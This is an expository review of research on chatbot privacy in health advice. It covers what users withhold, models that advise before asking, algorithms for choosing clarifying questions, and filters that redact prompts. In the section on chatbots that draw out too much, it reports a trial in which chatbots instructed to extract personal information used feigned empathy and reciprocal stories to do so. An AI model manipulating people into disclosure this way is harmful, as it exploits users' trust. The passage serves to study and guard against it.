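One common reason people withhold facts from a chatbot is fear of who else might read the conversation. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 people in the US, all assigned female at birth, who had asked general-purpose chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen said they had deliberately withheld information, such as their names or details of their health. Eleven had disclosed personal details, so at least eight had done both.

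Their willingness to share depended on the subject. Most felt comfortable or neutral about discussing reproductive health with a chatbot, but twelve were warier about abortion. Of the nine who lived in states that ban abortion, six said they would avoid asking chatbots about it, mainly because of the legal risk. One of the nine had wanted to ask about miscarriage and decided not to. Another asked only general questions and accepted that she would get only general answers. That choice is reasonable for someone who knows what she is giving up, but a person who leaves out a prescription usually doesn't know, because nothing in the reply shows that mentioning it would have changed the advice.

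Hobbs, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *I had nobody to turn to*, found similar fears in a survey of 73 people, 60 of them LGBTQ+. One participant, who otherwise felt positive about chatbots, wouldn't mention his gender or sexuality in case the government was tracking transgender people. Others confided in a chatbot because it felt safer than the people around them, including one who had asked about sexual orientation and transition while still in the closet. Hobbs and colleagues point out that people who hide their identity from those around them also have the most to lose if the conversation leaks.

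People also share things they consider sensitive. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025) surveyed 300 ChatGPT users in the US. While 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, 47% said they discussed their health with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. These answers can be consistent, since people also tell doctors sensitive things when they think the help is worth it.

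Each participant also rated 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations were shared with someone else. They found the sharing more appropriate if they had consented in advance than if nobody had told them, and if the conversations were anonymous and contained no identifying details. Whether the recipient was a hospital, an insurer or a technology company made no detectable difference. This result fits poorly with contextual integrity, a theory in which the recipient is central. The significant effects were small. Collecting data without telling the user lowered the rating by about 4 points out of 100, and the average rating was 38. People who dislike nearly every version of a scenario may not distinguish much between them.

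These studies all rely on what people say about themselves. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Hadi Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) instead watched ten computer science students use a simulated ChatGPT for tasks such as searching a lease or drafting an email. The students didn't know the study was about privacy. Eight showed no concern about the sensitive details in the material and shared most of them. One withheld a few at first but later stopped, and one barely used the chatbot.

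In a second session, a panel appeared whenever a student tried to send details such as names, addresses or Social Security numbers, and offered to remove or replace them. Of the nine students who tried to send several such details, three anonymized everything the panel flagged, five anonymized some of it and one sent it all. By design, the panel did not flag health or financial details, and only one student looked for what it had missed. The details were fictional, so the students may have taken less care than they would with their own secrets. Still, people who say they are cautious may not be thinking about privacy during a task.

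Other people are willing to share but don't know what an adviser needs. *Metacognitive Demands and Strategies While Using Off-The-Shelf AI Conversational Agents* (Ramesh, Daneshzand and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 15 people thought aloud while asking a chatbot about invented health problems. Eight said the empty text box left them unsure what to disclose. One wondered whether to start with a few symptoms or "my entire medical history". Five were willing to give personal details but first tested the chatbot with questions they could already answer, such as what migraines are. Four avoided personal details and asked only broad questions.

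An adviser that demands a medical history in its first reply may therefore drive away people who would have shared the relevant part later. But it can't just wait for them to bring it up, because many don't know which part is relevant.

### Models that advise before they ask

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, use the term "preformulation gap" for the distance between a patient's vague or misleading first message and a description a clinician could act on. They used four cases written by physicians to test how models handle this gap. In one, a person is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. In later messages, the person mentions thirst, a "sugar problem", a skipped injection and odd breathing. Together these suggest diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic.

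In July 2026, the researchers gave these cases to three models chosen to approximate ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. In 9 of the 12 combinations of case and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. All three models' replies did this in the vomiting case, and none included a question about chronic illness or regular medicines. Some replies also included questions, but a sick person might read the advice about bland food and fluids and close the chat before reaching them. The replies were most cautious when a patient reported chest pain, so the problem was worst when the first message sounded harmless.

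The researchers then instructed the models to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving any advice. With this instruction, no first reply gave home-care advice, but the models didn't necessarily ask the right questions. In separate runs, a simulated patient revealed clinical facts only when asked, until a scripted message mentioned the skipped insulin. Diabetes came up before that message in one of three runs without the instruction and in none of the three with it. Every model recognized the danger once the patient mentioned the insulin, so the models evidently knew why diabetes mattered even when they hadn't asked about it.

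In a case about calf pain, by contrast, a long car ride that raised the risk of a blood clot came up in all six runs. The models may have learned to ask about travel when someone has a sore leg but not about insulin when someone is vomiting. Because each combination was run only once, the test shows that these failures happen but not how often.

In *AIPatient Arena*, Niu, Yu and colleagues (2026) built simulated patients from the hospital records of 437 real ones and had 12 models interview them, one question at a time, up to a fixed limit. An AI judge then counted specific mistakes. For most models, the most common gap in the information they gathered was past medical history. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical model, omitted it in 62% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 95%.

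| Model | Omitted past medical history | Repeated questions | Failed to follow up uncertain answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66% | 10% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 6% | 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 1% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63% | 16% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 6% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 had the best overall score of the 12 models and almost never repeated itself, but it left out past medical history far more often than GPT-4o did. It may have used its limited questions on the current illness, which would help with a diagnosis but could miss a warfarin prescription. The patients came from intensive care, so their histories were probably longer and more important than those of most people who consult a chatbot. Clinicians broadly agreed with the judge's scores, but they reviewed interviews by only four of the models.

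Nearly every model failed to follow up on uncertain answers at least 90% of the time. If the person with the headache answered a question about other medicines with "something for my heart, I think", a pharmacist would ask for its name, but most of these models probably wouldn't.

When Niu and colleagues looked only at cases in which the conversation had produced enough information, diagnosis scores were higher by 0.15 to 0.28 points out of 5, but medication safety scores hardly changed. This fits the earlier evidence that models don't always use the facts they have.

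### Planning the questions in advance

RAISE, the two-stage method that Wu and colleagues built alongside the PENGUIN benchmark, does much of its planning before any user arrives.

In the offline stage, the software takes sample questions from people whose full profiles it already has. It reveals the ten profile attributes to the model in different orders and scores the model's replies as it reveals more. Even three of the ten can be ordered in 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ways, so the software can't try every order. It uses a tree search, in which each branch is a choice of what to reveal next, and mostly explores the branches that have produced good replies so far. It then stores the best order it found for each sample question.

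In the online stage, a real user asks a new question. The software finds a similar stored question and requests one attribute at a time, following that question's order. After each answer, a separate check tests whether the model has enough information to reply. If it doesn't, the software requests the next attribute.

RAISE asked an average of 2.7 questions and raised safety scores by up to 31.6% compared with the same models without it. Giving the models all ten attributes had raised scores by 43% on average, so a few well-chosen answers seem to provide much of the benefit. (The 31.6% is a best case, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.)

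RAISE has two weaknesses that matter for health advice. It can only ask about PENGUIN's ten coarse attributes, so it would still miss the blood thinner. It also relies on a language model to judge whether it has enough information, and factor coverage bias could distort that judgment.

### Asking only what separates the plausible answers

Abbasian, Farahani and colleagues (2026), in *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries*, take the choice of question away from the language model. Their software uses a knowledge graph, a database of medical concepts and the links between them. For a question about symptoms, it works like this:

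1. The software matches the user's words to symptoms in the graph.
2. It retrieves up to eight diagnoses linked to those symptoms and treats them as equally likely.
3. For each symptom the user hasn't mentioned, it calculates how far a yes or no would narrow the list on average, and it selects the most useful one.
4. A language model words the question but can't change what it asks about.
5. The software removes every diagnosis that conflicts with the answer and goes back to step 3.

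It stops when one diagnosis remains, when no further question would help, or after five questions. It then passes the original query and the answers to a chatbot, which writes the reply.

Step 3 measures information in bits, as in the earlier comparison of gender and blood thinners. Eight equally likely diagnoses amount to 3 bits of uncertainty. Asking about a symptom linked to four of them gains 1 bit, because either answer halves the list. Asking about a symptom linked to only one has a 1 in 8 chance of identifying the diagnosis and otherwise leaves seven possibilities. Its expected gain is 3 − (7/8 × log₂ 7) ≈ 0.54 bits, so the software asks about the first symptom.

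A second version judges whether a food is safe for the user. Its list contains only conditions that would make that food risky, so every question is relevant to the advice. It can ask about a whole family of conditions at once, so a single "no" rules out several without the user having to discuss each one. It stops asking as soon as the user confirms a condition that makes the food unsafe, so they don't have to reveal any others.

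Abbasian and colleagues tested the first version on 1,034 synthetic patients with five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The models ranked the exact diagnosis first in 58% to 71% of cases with the extra questions, and in at most 11% without them. The 11% figure exaggerates the improvement. A program that always answered "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29%, so the models were probably losing points for naming a related illness or using a different term. For broad categories of illness, scores rose from 75–84% to 89–91%.

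The food test had 487 queries, and in 186 of them the food was unsafe for the patient. The most dangerous mistake was to call one of these foods safe.

| Model | Unsafe foods called safe, answering directly | Unsafe foods called safe, with the knowledge-graph method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42 | 6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | 26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8 | 8 |
| Mistral Large | 9 | 9 |

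Overall accuracy improved for all five models, but Gemini 3.1 Pro missed five times as many unsafe foods. Its accuracy still rose because it had fewer false alarms. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have adopted a change that made the model's advice more dangerous.

The food results are also a weak test of the value of asking, because the models that answered directly already had the patient's condition in their prompts. They mostly show the effect of adding evidence from the graph.

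The simulated patients always answered yes or no correctly. Real people make mistakes, and one wrong answer can permanently rule out the right diagnosis. For example, someone who knows their pills only as Coumadin, a brand of the anticoagulant warfarin, might say no when asked if they take an anticoagulant. The food version asked six questions on average and as many as eleven, and nobody has tested whether patients would put up with that many.

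The diagnosis version is designed to reduce uncertainty, so it can also produce questions whose answers don't affect the advice, such as those that distinguish between two throat infections with the same treatment. Grouping the diagnoses by what the person should do next would bring the method closer to the necessity test.

### Wording the question

Once the adviser has decided which fact to ask for, the wording of the question affects how much the person reveals and whether the answer is useful. "Tell me about your medical history" invites far more detail than the adviser needs to recommend a painkiller, and the person might still not mention that they take warfarin. "Do you take a blood thinner, such as warfarin (Coumadin) or apixaban (Eliquis)?" needs only a yes or no, and it helps people who didn't know that blood thinners were relevant. Including the drug names helps because some people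 know what their tablets are called but not what they do.

A combined question can reveal even less. The adviser could ask whether the person takes a blood thinner, is pregnant, or has kidney disease or a past stomach ulcer, without asking which. A yes is a reason to avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor has approved it, and the company doesn't learn which one applies. This works only while every item leads to the same advice. If the person then asks how much acetaminophen they can take each day for a month, the adviser has to ask about warfarin separately because it affects the answer.

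Yes-or-no questions suit facts the adviser already knows to look for. They work badly for symptoms, because people describe sensations in their own words and a narrow question can miss what is unusual. An open question followed by one or two specific ones is probably better for symptoms. An adviser should also accept "I'm not sure" and follow it up, which few models in *AIPatient Arena* did.

For numbers, a range is often enough. A financial adviser can ask whether someone's savings would cover three months of expenses without asking for the balance. Similarly, the students in the study by Hadi Nezhad and colleagues replaced an address with a state and postal code, keeping just enough detail for the chatbot to estimate travel times. The ranges should match the points at which the advice changes. If a rule applies from age 75, an age band of 60 to 79 is too wide to show whether it applies.

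Giving a reason should also help. Eight of the ten students decided what to share based partly on whether the chatbot needed it for the task. An adviser could say, "Blood thinners make ibuprofen risky, so I need to know before I suggest a painkiller." This lets people judge for themselves whether the information is relevant, and it may remind them of a similar medicine that the adviser didn't mention. The reason has to be true and specific, because one like "to personalize your experience" would justify collecting anything.

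The person also needs an obvious way to decline to answer. A button marked "I'd rather not say" is simple to add. If someone ignores a question about blood thinners, a model may proceed as if they don't take any, whereas an explicit refusal shows that the fact is still unknown. The button should be as easy to find as the other answers, and the adviser shouldn't ask again in different words unless the conversation has changed what is at stake.

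Some participants in the study by Ramesh and colleagues invited the chatbot to ask everything it needed to know, and the long list of questions overwhelmed them. Asking one question at a time is easier to manage, and it also protects privacy because an early answer can make later questions unnecessary.

Most of these recommendations are inferences from what people said and did in small studies. None of the studies randomly assigned people to different wordings of the same health question and measured how many gave the fact that mattered. That experiment would be cheap, and it should also measure how much unnecessary information people gave in response to each wording.

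### Chatbots that draw out too much

The skills that help an adviser learn about a prescription can also lead people to reveal information it doesn't need. Participants told Kaleva and colleagues that follow-up questions had encouraged them to disclose more. One said that ChatGPT was the only place that proactively asked her for information. Another said the exchange felt more intimate, which made it easier to give details.

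A chatbot can have this effect without seeming human. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 people who had perceived empathy from a chatbot. Most didn't believe that an AI could share their feelings or care about them. They still disclosed more sensitive information than they otherwise would have, because the chatbot was helpful and seemed to understand their situation in depth. California requires some companion chatbots to remind users that they are talking to a machine, but a reminder would do little to reduce this kind of disclosure, because these people already knew.

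Cao and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Lee and colleagues in which people disclosed more to a chatbot that talked about its own feelings. Friends ordinarily respond to such disclosures with their own out of politeness, and a chatbot that invents feelings to get an answer exploits that habit.

The clearest evidence on deliberate manipulation comes from a randomized trial with 502 participants, published in 2025 by Xiao Zhan and colleagues. Chatbots instructed to extract personal information obtained significantly more of it than ordinary chatbots did. The most effective strategies were social, such as offering empathy and sharing stories in return. People didn't perceive these strategies as especially risky, so they may be less guarded than when a chatbot crudely demands data.

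An adviser for people in crisis can't respond to this by being cold. Someone who mentions suicidal thoughts and gets a form to fill in may stop talking. A developer can instead separate the tone from the choice of questions. In the knowledge-graph method, ordinary software chooses the questions and the language model only words them, so a warm style can't add new subjects. The model's wording could still put emotional pressure on the user, so the developer would also need to review it or write the most sensitive questions by hand.

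The number of facts an adviser collects is a poor measure of its success, because a model rewarded for longer conversations or fuller profiles may learn to get people to disclose more than the advice requires. A better measure is the share of relevant facts the adviser obtains, with a penalty for each sensitive fact it collects that couldn't have changed the advice.

### Connecting the whole record

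An adviser that can read a person's medical records may not have to ask. The records can supply facts that the person has forgotten or never understood, and they don't depend on how well the person describes their illness. As the next step for their method, Abbasian and colleagues propose that the software first look for the answer in health records or wearable devices, and ask the patient only if it finds nothing.

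Looking up the missing facts is easier for the patient than answering questions, but it isn't necessarily more private. A patient who is asked a question can see what the adviser wants to know and decline to answer, whereas a lookup can happen without their knowledge. The lookup may also give the company far more information than the question required.

Many people seem to dislike this kind of access. Tran and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 0 to 100, how willing they would be to let a chatbot use other personal data in return for more personalized replies. The average was 35 for search history, 21 for access to their devices and 17 for email. Offering a subscription worth $200 a month raised the figure for email only to 25. The survey didn't ask about medical records, and people might feel differently when the benefit is safety rather than convenience. KFF's March poll showed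 that some people do upload medical information.

Records are also less complete than they look. A hospital's file may leave out a prescription from another clinic or the aspirin someone buys at a supermarket. It may still list a drug the person stopped taking last year. A correct entry doesn't help if the software's search misses it, as the tests with 2,000 stored facts showed.

A narrower connection would keep most of the benefit. The record system could return only yes or no to a specific query, such as whether the list of current medicines includes a blood thinner. If yes, the adviser would confirm it: "Your record lists a blood thinner. Do you still take it?" If not, the adviser would still ask, because the person could be taking one that isn't listed.

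Confirming a fact aloud has its own risk when people share an account or a screen. One participant in the study by Kaleva and colleagues shared an account with a partner, and the chatbot revealed the partner's health information. That participant found it funny, but someone hiding a pregnancy from an abusive partner would not. The adviser could ask whether the person can talk privately before it reads anything sensitive back to them. (How long a company should keep what it finds is a question about storage.)

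### Inferring facts from behavior

An adviser can also guess a fact from the way someone writes or uses the service. The person doesn't have to answer anything, but they can't correct a wrong guess if they don't know about it.

Age is the main example in current products. In January 2026, OpenAI introduced age prediction in ChatGPT to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The estimate is based on how long the account has existed, the times of day when the person is active, patterns of use over time and any age the person has stated. If the user is probably a minor, or the estimate is inconclusive, ChatGPT applies stricter rules on subjects such as self-harm, sexual role-play and extreme dieting. Adults placed under these rules can restore full access by verifying their age, for instance with a selfie.

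OpenAI gave no error rates in its announcement. The Wall Street Journal later reported that, at one point, the system had classified about 12% of minors as adults. That figure may well be out of date, and it doesn't cover adults mistaken for minors, which also matters because there are many more adults.

Suppose that 10% of users are minors, and that the system misses 12% of them and wrongly flags 5% of adults. (The 10% and 5% are invented.) Among 1,000 users, it would flag 88 of the 100 minors and 45 of the 900 adults. About a third of the people it treated as children (45 of 133) would be adults. To correct the mistake, those adults would have to hand over a picture of their face or an identity document, either of which reveals far more than the age bracket the service needed.

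A selfie doesn't always establish a user's age either. In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested software that estimates age from faces. On a set of visa photos, the most accurate program was off by about three years on average, so it could easily estimate a 19-year-old's age as 16.

A rough guess about a user's age may still be useful for choosing a default level of protection. Most users don't have to do anything, and many children would lie if a form asked for their age. The guess is much less useful for individual advice, because a system that sorts users into adults and minors can't tell whether someone is 75, and the AI could simply ask.

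Inferences about health can do more damage. All 18 participants in the study by Kaleva and colleagues thought chatbots inferred things about them, and 13 were comfortable with it. Six worried about mistakes. One imagined asking about abortion out of curiosity, later having a miscarriage, and seeing her chat history misread as evidence of an abortion. If the chatbot asked her, she could correct the mistake, but an inference made without asking might stay in her profile until someone else acted on it.

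Guesses are safest when they can only make an adviser more careful. If the person with the headache mentions regular blood tests at a heart clinic, the adviser has good reason to ask about blood thinners, and a wrong guess only adds an unnecessary question. If the person mentions training for a marathon, the adviser might guess that they are young and healthy and skip the question. But some marathon runners take warfarin, a blood thinner, and for them skipping the question could lead to a stomach bleed.

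## Removing details before a question is sent

Even an adviser that asks only necessary questions can receive too much information, because people paste in letters, test results and long accounts of their lives. A filter can edit a message before it leaves the person's phone or computer. It can change a sensitive detail in three ways:

- *Redaction* deletes the detail, either leaving a marker such as "NAME1" in its place or rewriting the sentence so that no gap shows.
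- *Abstraction* replaces it with something vaguer, such as a country instead of a city.
- *Substitution* replaces it with an invented detail of the same kind, such as a different city.

### One question, six versions

Suppose the person with the headache types: "I'm Alex Moore from Albany. I take warfarin for an irregular heartbeat. What can I take for a headache?" Depending on the filter, a cloud model might receive any of these versions:

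| Edit | What the model receives before the question | Likely effect on the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Redact the name and town | "I take warfarin for an irregular heartbeat." | None |
| Redact the diagnosis as well | "I take warfarin." | None for this question |
| Abstract the drug to its type | "I take a blood thinner." | Still rules out ibuprofen, but may lose the warning about heavy use of acetaminophen with warfarin |
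| Redact the drug and leave a marker | "I take MEDICINE1." | Uncertain; a careful model would ask which medicine |
| Redact the drug without a trace | Nothing | Dangerous, because ibuprofen suits most people |
| Substitute another drug | "I take cetirizine for hay fever." | Most dangerous, because the model has a false reason to think ibuprofen is safe |

A model that receives only the question might still ask about other medicines. A mention of cetirizine gives it less reason to ask, and it may reassure the person that the two drugs don't interact.

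Abstraction works if the vaguer description still separates the cases that need different advice. In a question about taking ibuprofen, "a blood thinner" is specific enough to replace the name of a drug the person already takes, but "a regular medicine" is too vague. *What You Prompt is What You Get* (2026) suggests telling a model that a patient's glucose levels put them at higher cardiovascular risk, instead of sending the readings. That could be enough for a question about heart health, but not for someone deciding how much insulin to take before bed.

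Names and addresses can usually be deleted without a vaguer replacement, because the advice rarely depends on them. Abstracting them, or replacing them with something vaguer, can also protect less than it seems to. *BodhiPromptShield* (2026), which compares several ways of editing prompts, reports that abstraction keeps prompts useful but doesn't control the exposure of identifiers.

### Finding the least revealing prompt

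In *Operationalizing Data Minimization for Privacy-Preserving LLM Prompting*, published in October 2025, Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li treat this editing as a constrained optimization problem. The aim is to make the prompt as private as possible while keeping the reply above a minimum quality:

maximize Priv(τ(x; a)) subject to Util(R(F(τ(x; a)))) ≥ γ

- x is the original message, and a is the list of actions, one for each sensitive detail: keep, abstract or redact.
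- τ(x; a) is the edited message.
- F is the model that replies, and R puts the original details back into its reply where they belong.
- Priv measures privacy, Util measures the quality of the reply, and γ is the lowest acceptable quality.

Under this rule, no gain in privacy can make up for a reply below the minimum quality, so the method's safety depends on how accurately it measures quality.

With three possible actions for each detail, a message with four sensitive details has 3⁴ = 81 versions, and one with ten has 59,049. The algorithm avoids testing most of them:

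1. It redacts and then abstracts each detail separately, leaving the others alone. If the reply fails both times, it marks that detail as one it must keep.
2. It redacts all the other details at once, or abstracts those that failed when redacted in step 1, and tests the reply.
3. If the reply fails, it creates new versions, each of which restores one detail by one step, from redacted to abstracted or from abstracted to original.
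4. It tests the most private version that it hasn't tried yet, and repeats step 3 until a reply passes.

The researchers trained a small model to pick the more private of two versions. Its choices matched those of human raters 71% of the time, and 89% of the time on pairs where the raters largely agreed with each other.

The headache question shows why the algorithm needs the later steps. Redacting "warfarin" alone might not spoil the reply, because a good model could infer from the irregular heartbeat that the person takes a blood thinner. Redacting the heartbeat alone doesn't matter either. Step 1 would therefore mark neither as essential, and step 2 would remove both, leaving nothing in the question to suggest a blood thinner. If the reply then failed, the algorithm would restore details and might stop at "I take a blood thinner". A filter that judged each detail separately could delete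 both and leave the error uncorrected.

The researchers ran the search on 315 real chatbot messages and 218 medical and legal exam questions, with nine models. For the chatbot messages, the share of sensitive details it could remove depended heavily on the model that had to reply:

| Model that replied | Redacted | Abstracted | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 8.6% | 5.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.8% | 11.2% | 14.0% |
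| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 69.9% | 12.0% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 19.3% | 11.0% | 69.7% |

The researchers call for more work on why stronger models need less personal context. These models may be better at guessing what is missing. Guessing helps people whose circumstances are typical, but it could hurt someone on warfarin who asks about a headache, since most people who ask about headaches don't take a blood thinner.

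Two other models then tried to recover the hidden details from the edited text. They recovered 3 to 8% of the redacted details and 6 to 15% of the abstracted ones, depending on the dataset. They had only one message to work from, whereas a chatbot company may also have the person's account details and earlier conversations.

The search is meant as a benchmark for faster methods that predict which details a model needs. It can't protect anyone's privacy in an ordinary chat because it must first send the model the original message, with every detail, to get the reply it uses to judge edited versions.

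Current models predict this badly. When asked to choose an action for each detail, most shared more than the search had found necessary for GPT-5. GPT-5 chose to redact only 13% of the details in the chatbot messages and to keep 29% unchanged. Most models preferred abstraction, even though they were told that redaction was more private.

### What counted as a good reply

Only 55 of the 2,009 sensitive details in the chatbot messages (2.7%) were about health, so these results don't show that people can safely withhold nearly all their health details when they ask for advice. Most of the other sensitive details were names, places, organizations and dates. For GPT-5, the search redacted 49 of the 55 health details.

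The quality check also had a serious weakness. For chatbot messages, GPT-4o judged whether the new reply covered the user's main points, using the reply to the original message as a standard "known to be good". If the model had overlooked the warfarin in the original message and recommended ibuprofen, redacting the warfarin would leave the reply unchanged, and it would probably pass. The check therefore misses the loss of facts that the model should have used but didn't. In U-SafeBench, the benchmark of requests that are dangerous for particular users, models often had the decisive fact and did not use it.

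The medical exam questions contained many more health facts, 743 in 108 questions, or about seven each. GPT-5 could still choose the right answer after the search had redacted 709 of them (95%). The model was probably no longer reasoning about the patient in most cases. The answer options and the remaining text may have revealed the answer, or the model may have remembered the question from its training data, a possibility the researchers raise.

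The choice of questions made this more likely. The researchers kept only questions that all nine models, including the one with half a billion parameters, had answered correctly five times in a row. This let them attribute any later failure to the editing, but it also limited the test to questions that even a very weak model could answer.

The search could also succeed through lucky guesses, because it stops at the first version that passes. Suppose a question has four options and the model guesses anew for each version, but gives the same guess all five times it answers that version. The chance that at least one of five versions passes is then 1 − 0.75⁵, or about 76%. The real chance is probably lower, because guesses on similar versions would often match.

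The models' own predictions for these exam questions look quite different:

| Model | Health facts the search redacted | Health facts the model chose to redact | Health facts the model chose to abstract | Health facts the model chose to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 52% | 43% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97% | 0% | 99% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 0% | 15% | 85% |

Claude Sonnet 4 overshared badly by the standard of the search. But it kept most of the health facts, which looks more sensible than the search result for someone seeking real medical advice.

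A test in which the private facts mattered more gave the opposite result. In *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (2026), a large cloud model without the private context scored 38.7 on a medical benchmark. A small local model with the context scored 50.1, and the two working together scored 66.4. On these questions, having the facts helped more than having the larger model. However, combining the models creates a privacy risk, because private information can leak to the cloud model through the words they produce jointly.

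Changing the quality check could make the search much safer. Zhou, Mireshghallah and Li's formula accepts any measure of quality, so a judge could receive all the facts about the person, as in context-aware evaluation, and check whether the reply to the edited message is safe for them. A reply recommending ibuprofen to someone on warfarin would then fail, even if the model had also recommended it before the edit.

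### When deletion costs little, and when it costs a lot

*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, September 2026) measured how the effect of an edit depends on what the person wants. Of its 9,757 prompts, 5,928 were real and 3,829 had personal details that the researchers had added.

The main experiment used 384 prompts with exactly five sensitive statements each. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed one statement at a time, rewriting the sentence so that it still read naturally, and then answered the original and edited prompts. A reward model, trained to predict which replies people prefer, scored both answers. The scores have no natural unit, so only their relative sizes mean much.

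Removing health details barely changed the score when the person wanted a task carried out (up 0.19) or wanted analysis (up 0.12), but lowered it by 5.78 when they wanted personal conversation or emotional support. The largest drop the researchers highlight was 14.25, which came from removing details about family, friends or colleagues from requests to carry out a task.

Substitution could do far more damage than deletion. When Gemini replaced health details with realistic invented ones in requests to carry out a task, the score was 14.04 points lower than after deletion. Deletion had raised the score by 0.19, so substitution lowered it by 13.85. The researchers explain that the model built its answer on a false premise. The same would happen if a filter replaced warfarin with cetirizine.

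In emotional support, substitution did slightly better than deletion, lowering the score by about 4.1 points instead of 5.8. This may be because the model can still write a sympathetic reply about an invented illness, but that reply could also include advice for the wrong illness.

In these results, an unchanged score doesn't show that deleting health facts is safe. A reward model may score a clear, friendly recommendation of ibuprofen higher than a cautious reply full of questions. The health results that the researchers highlight also leave out problem solving and guidance, the category that best fits a question about painkillers. Those results probably rest on few examples, too. Health details made up 3.1% of sensitive statements in the full dataset. If the share was similar in the 384 prompts, they contained only about 60 health details, spread across six kinds of task.

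### Facts that back each other up

Liu and colleagues also removed statements in pairs. For two statements A and B, they calculated an interaction score from the changes in quality (ΔR):

I = ΔR(A, B) − (ΔR(A) + ΔR(B))

The score is negative if removing both kinds of detail does more harm than the combined harm of removing each alone. Health details paired with interests and beliefs scored −6.05. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the two depend on each other, as when an illness explains a change in lifestyle. Details about behavior paired with social details scored +4.14, which they interpret as overlap. For example, "I'm a student" already implies that the person studies.

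The arithmetic may give the opposite sign. Suppose the warfarin and the irregular heartbeat overlap, so that removing either one loses no points but removing both loses 10. The interaction score is then −10 − (0 + 0) = −10, so overlap produces a negative score. If the two facts were useful only together, removing either one would lose 10 points and removing both would also lose 10, so the score would be −10 − (−10 − 10) = +10.

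A filter has to test deletions in combination because details can overlap. Overlap also matters for privacy. Deleting a mention of an irregular heartbeat but keeping the warfarin doesn't hide much, because anyone who knows what warfarin is for can guess that the person has a heart or clotting problem.

### Filters on the user's own device

A filter has to run somewhere the user trusts, or it sends the sensitive details to a different company. Two systems from 2024 showed that a small model on the user's own computer could do some of the filtering.

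*Rescriber* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a browser extension that highlights personal details in a ChatGPT message and lets the user redact each one or replace it with something more general. In a request to plan a day in New York, it could change a full street address to "near Central Park". When the reply arrives, the extension restores the original details on the user's screen.

*PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) automated more of the process. A local model writes a safer request, sends it to a stronger cloud model and uses the response to answer the user. The system kept reply quality high for 85.5% of queries and leaked 7.5% of the private information.

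Liu and colleagues used their results to build a newer filter, Veilmind-4B. They took Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and trained it on examples written by a larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The filter works in three stages:

1. It lists the sensitive statements in the message.
2. It decides whether to keep, remove or replace each one, and rewrites the message.
3. After the cloud model replies, it adjusts the reply to the user's real circumstances.

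The user can choose a mode that puts privacy first or one that puts the quality of the reply first. The researchers tested both on 200 prompts they had checked by hand:

| Filter | Replies judged as good as the original or better | Sensitive statements still sent |
|---|---|---|
| PAPILLON, optimized version | 24.0% | 32.3% |
| Qwen3-4B without training, privacy first | 65.5% | 52.6% |
| Veilmind-4B, privacy first | 66.0% | 40.5% |
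| Veilmind-4B, quality first | 87.0% | 72.8% |

In the privacy-first mode, training made the filter reveal less without reducing quality, but Veilmind-4B still sent 40% of the sensitive statements. In the quality-first mode, training improved the replies but raised the share of sensitive statements sent from 62.9% to 72.8%. The DeepSeek model that wrote the training examples also judged the replies, so the scores may favor the filter trained on its style.

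PAPILLON did much worse here than in its developers' own test. The two tests used different prompts and judges, and Liu and colleagues counted a much wider range of information as sensitive, including hobbies and opinions. Anyone choosing a filter should therefore test it on the kinds of messages their users send.

Neither mode was tested for dangerous advice, and the instructions behind the training examples are worrying. In the privacy-first mode, they let the filter keep a detail only if the question can't be answered without it. Someone on warfarin who asks what to take for a headache can get an answer without mentioning the warfarin, but following that answer may cause a stomach bleed. The shared guidelines for both modes also describe health information in problem solving as "often removable if it is irrelevant noise", which leaves a filter with four billion parameters to recognize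 what is irrelevant.

### Putting the details back

The third stage could catch the mistake, because the local model is instructed to restore a medical condition when it affects safety or the recommendation. If the cloud model suggests ibuprofen, the local model could check this against the original message and warn the person about the interaction with warfarin. To do so, it must recognize the interaction and overrule a much stronger model, but it is also instructed to preserve that model's conclusions unless the private facts clearly require a change.

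One of the paper's examples shows how an early edit can distort the final answer. A user asked for the most scenic route to drive from Belgrade to Rome. The filter changed this to a question about *traveling* from a city in the Balkans to one in Italy, and the cloud model suggested an overnight ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari. The local model restored Belgrade, Rome and the car but kept the ferry. The reply still received full marks for usefulness. This error would do little harm, but the same kind of error in a question about a prescription could put someone in hospital.

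Filtering worked better in another example, where a user with an avoidant attachment style (a tendency to pull away from close relationships) asked how to become more secure. The filter removed the attachment style, and the cloud model gave general advice that covered several insecure styles. The local model then picked out what applied to this user. This works when the cloud model's reply already includes the right advice, so the local model only has to select it.

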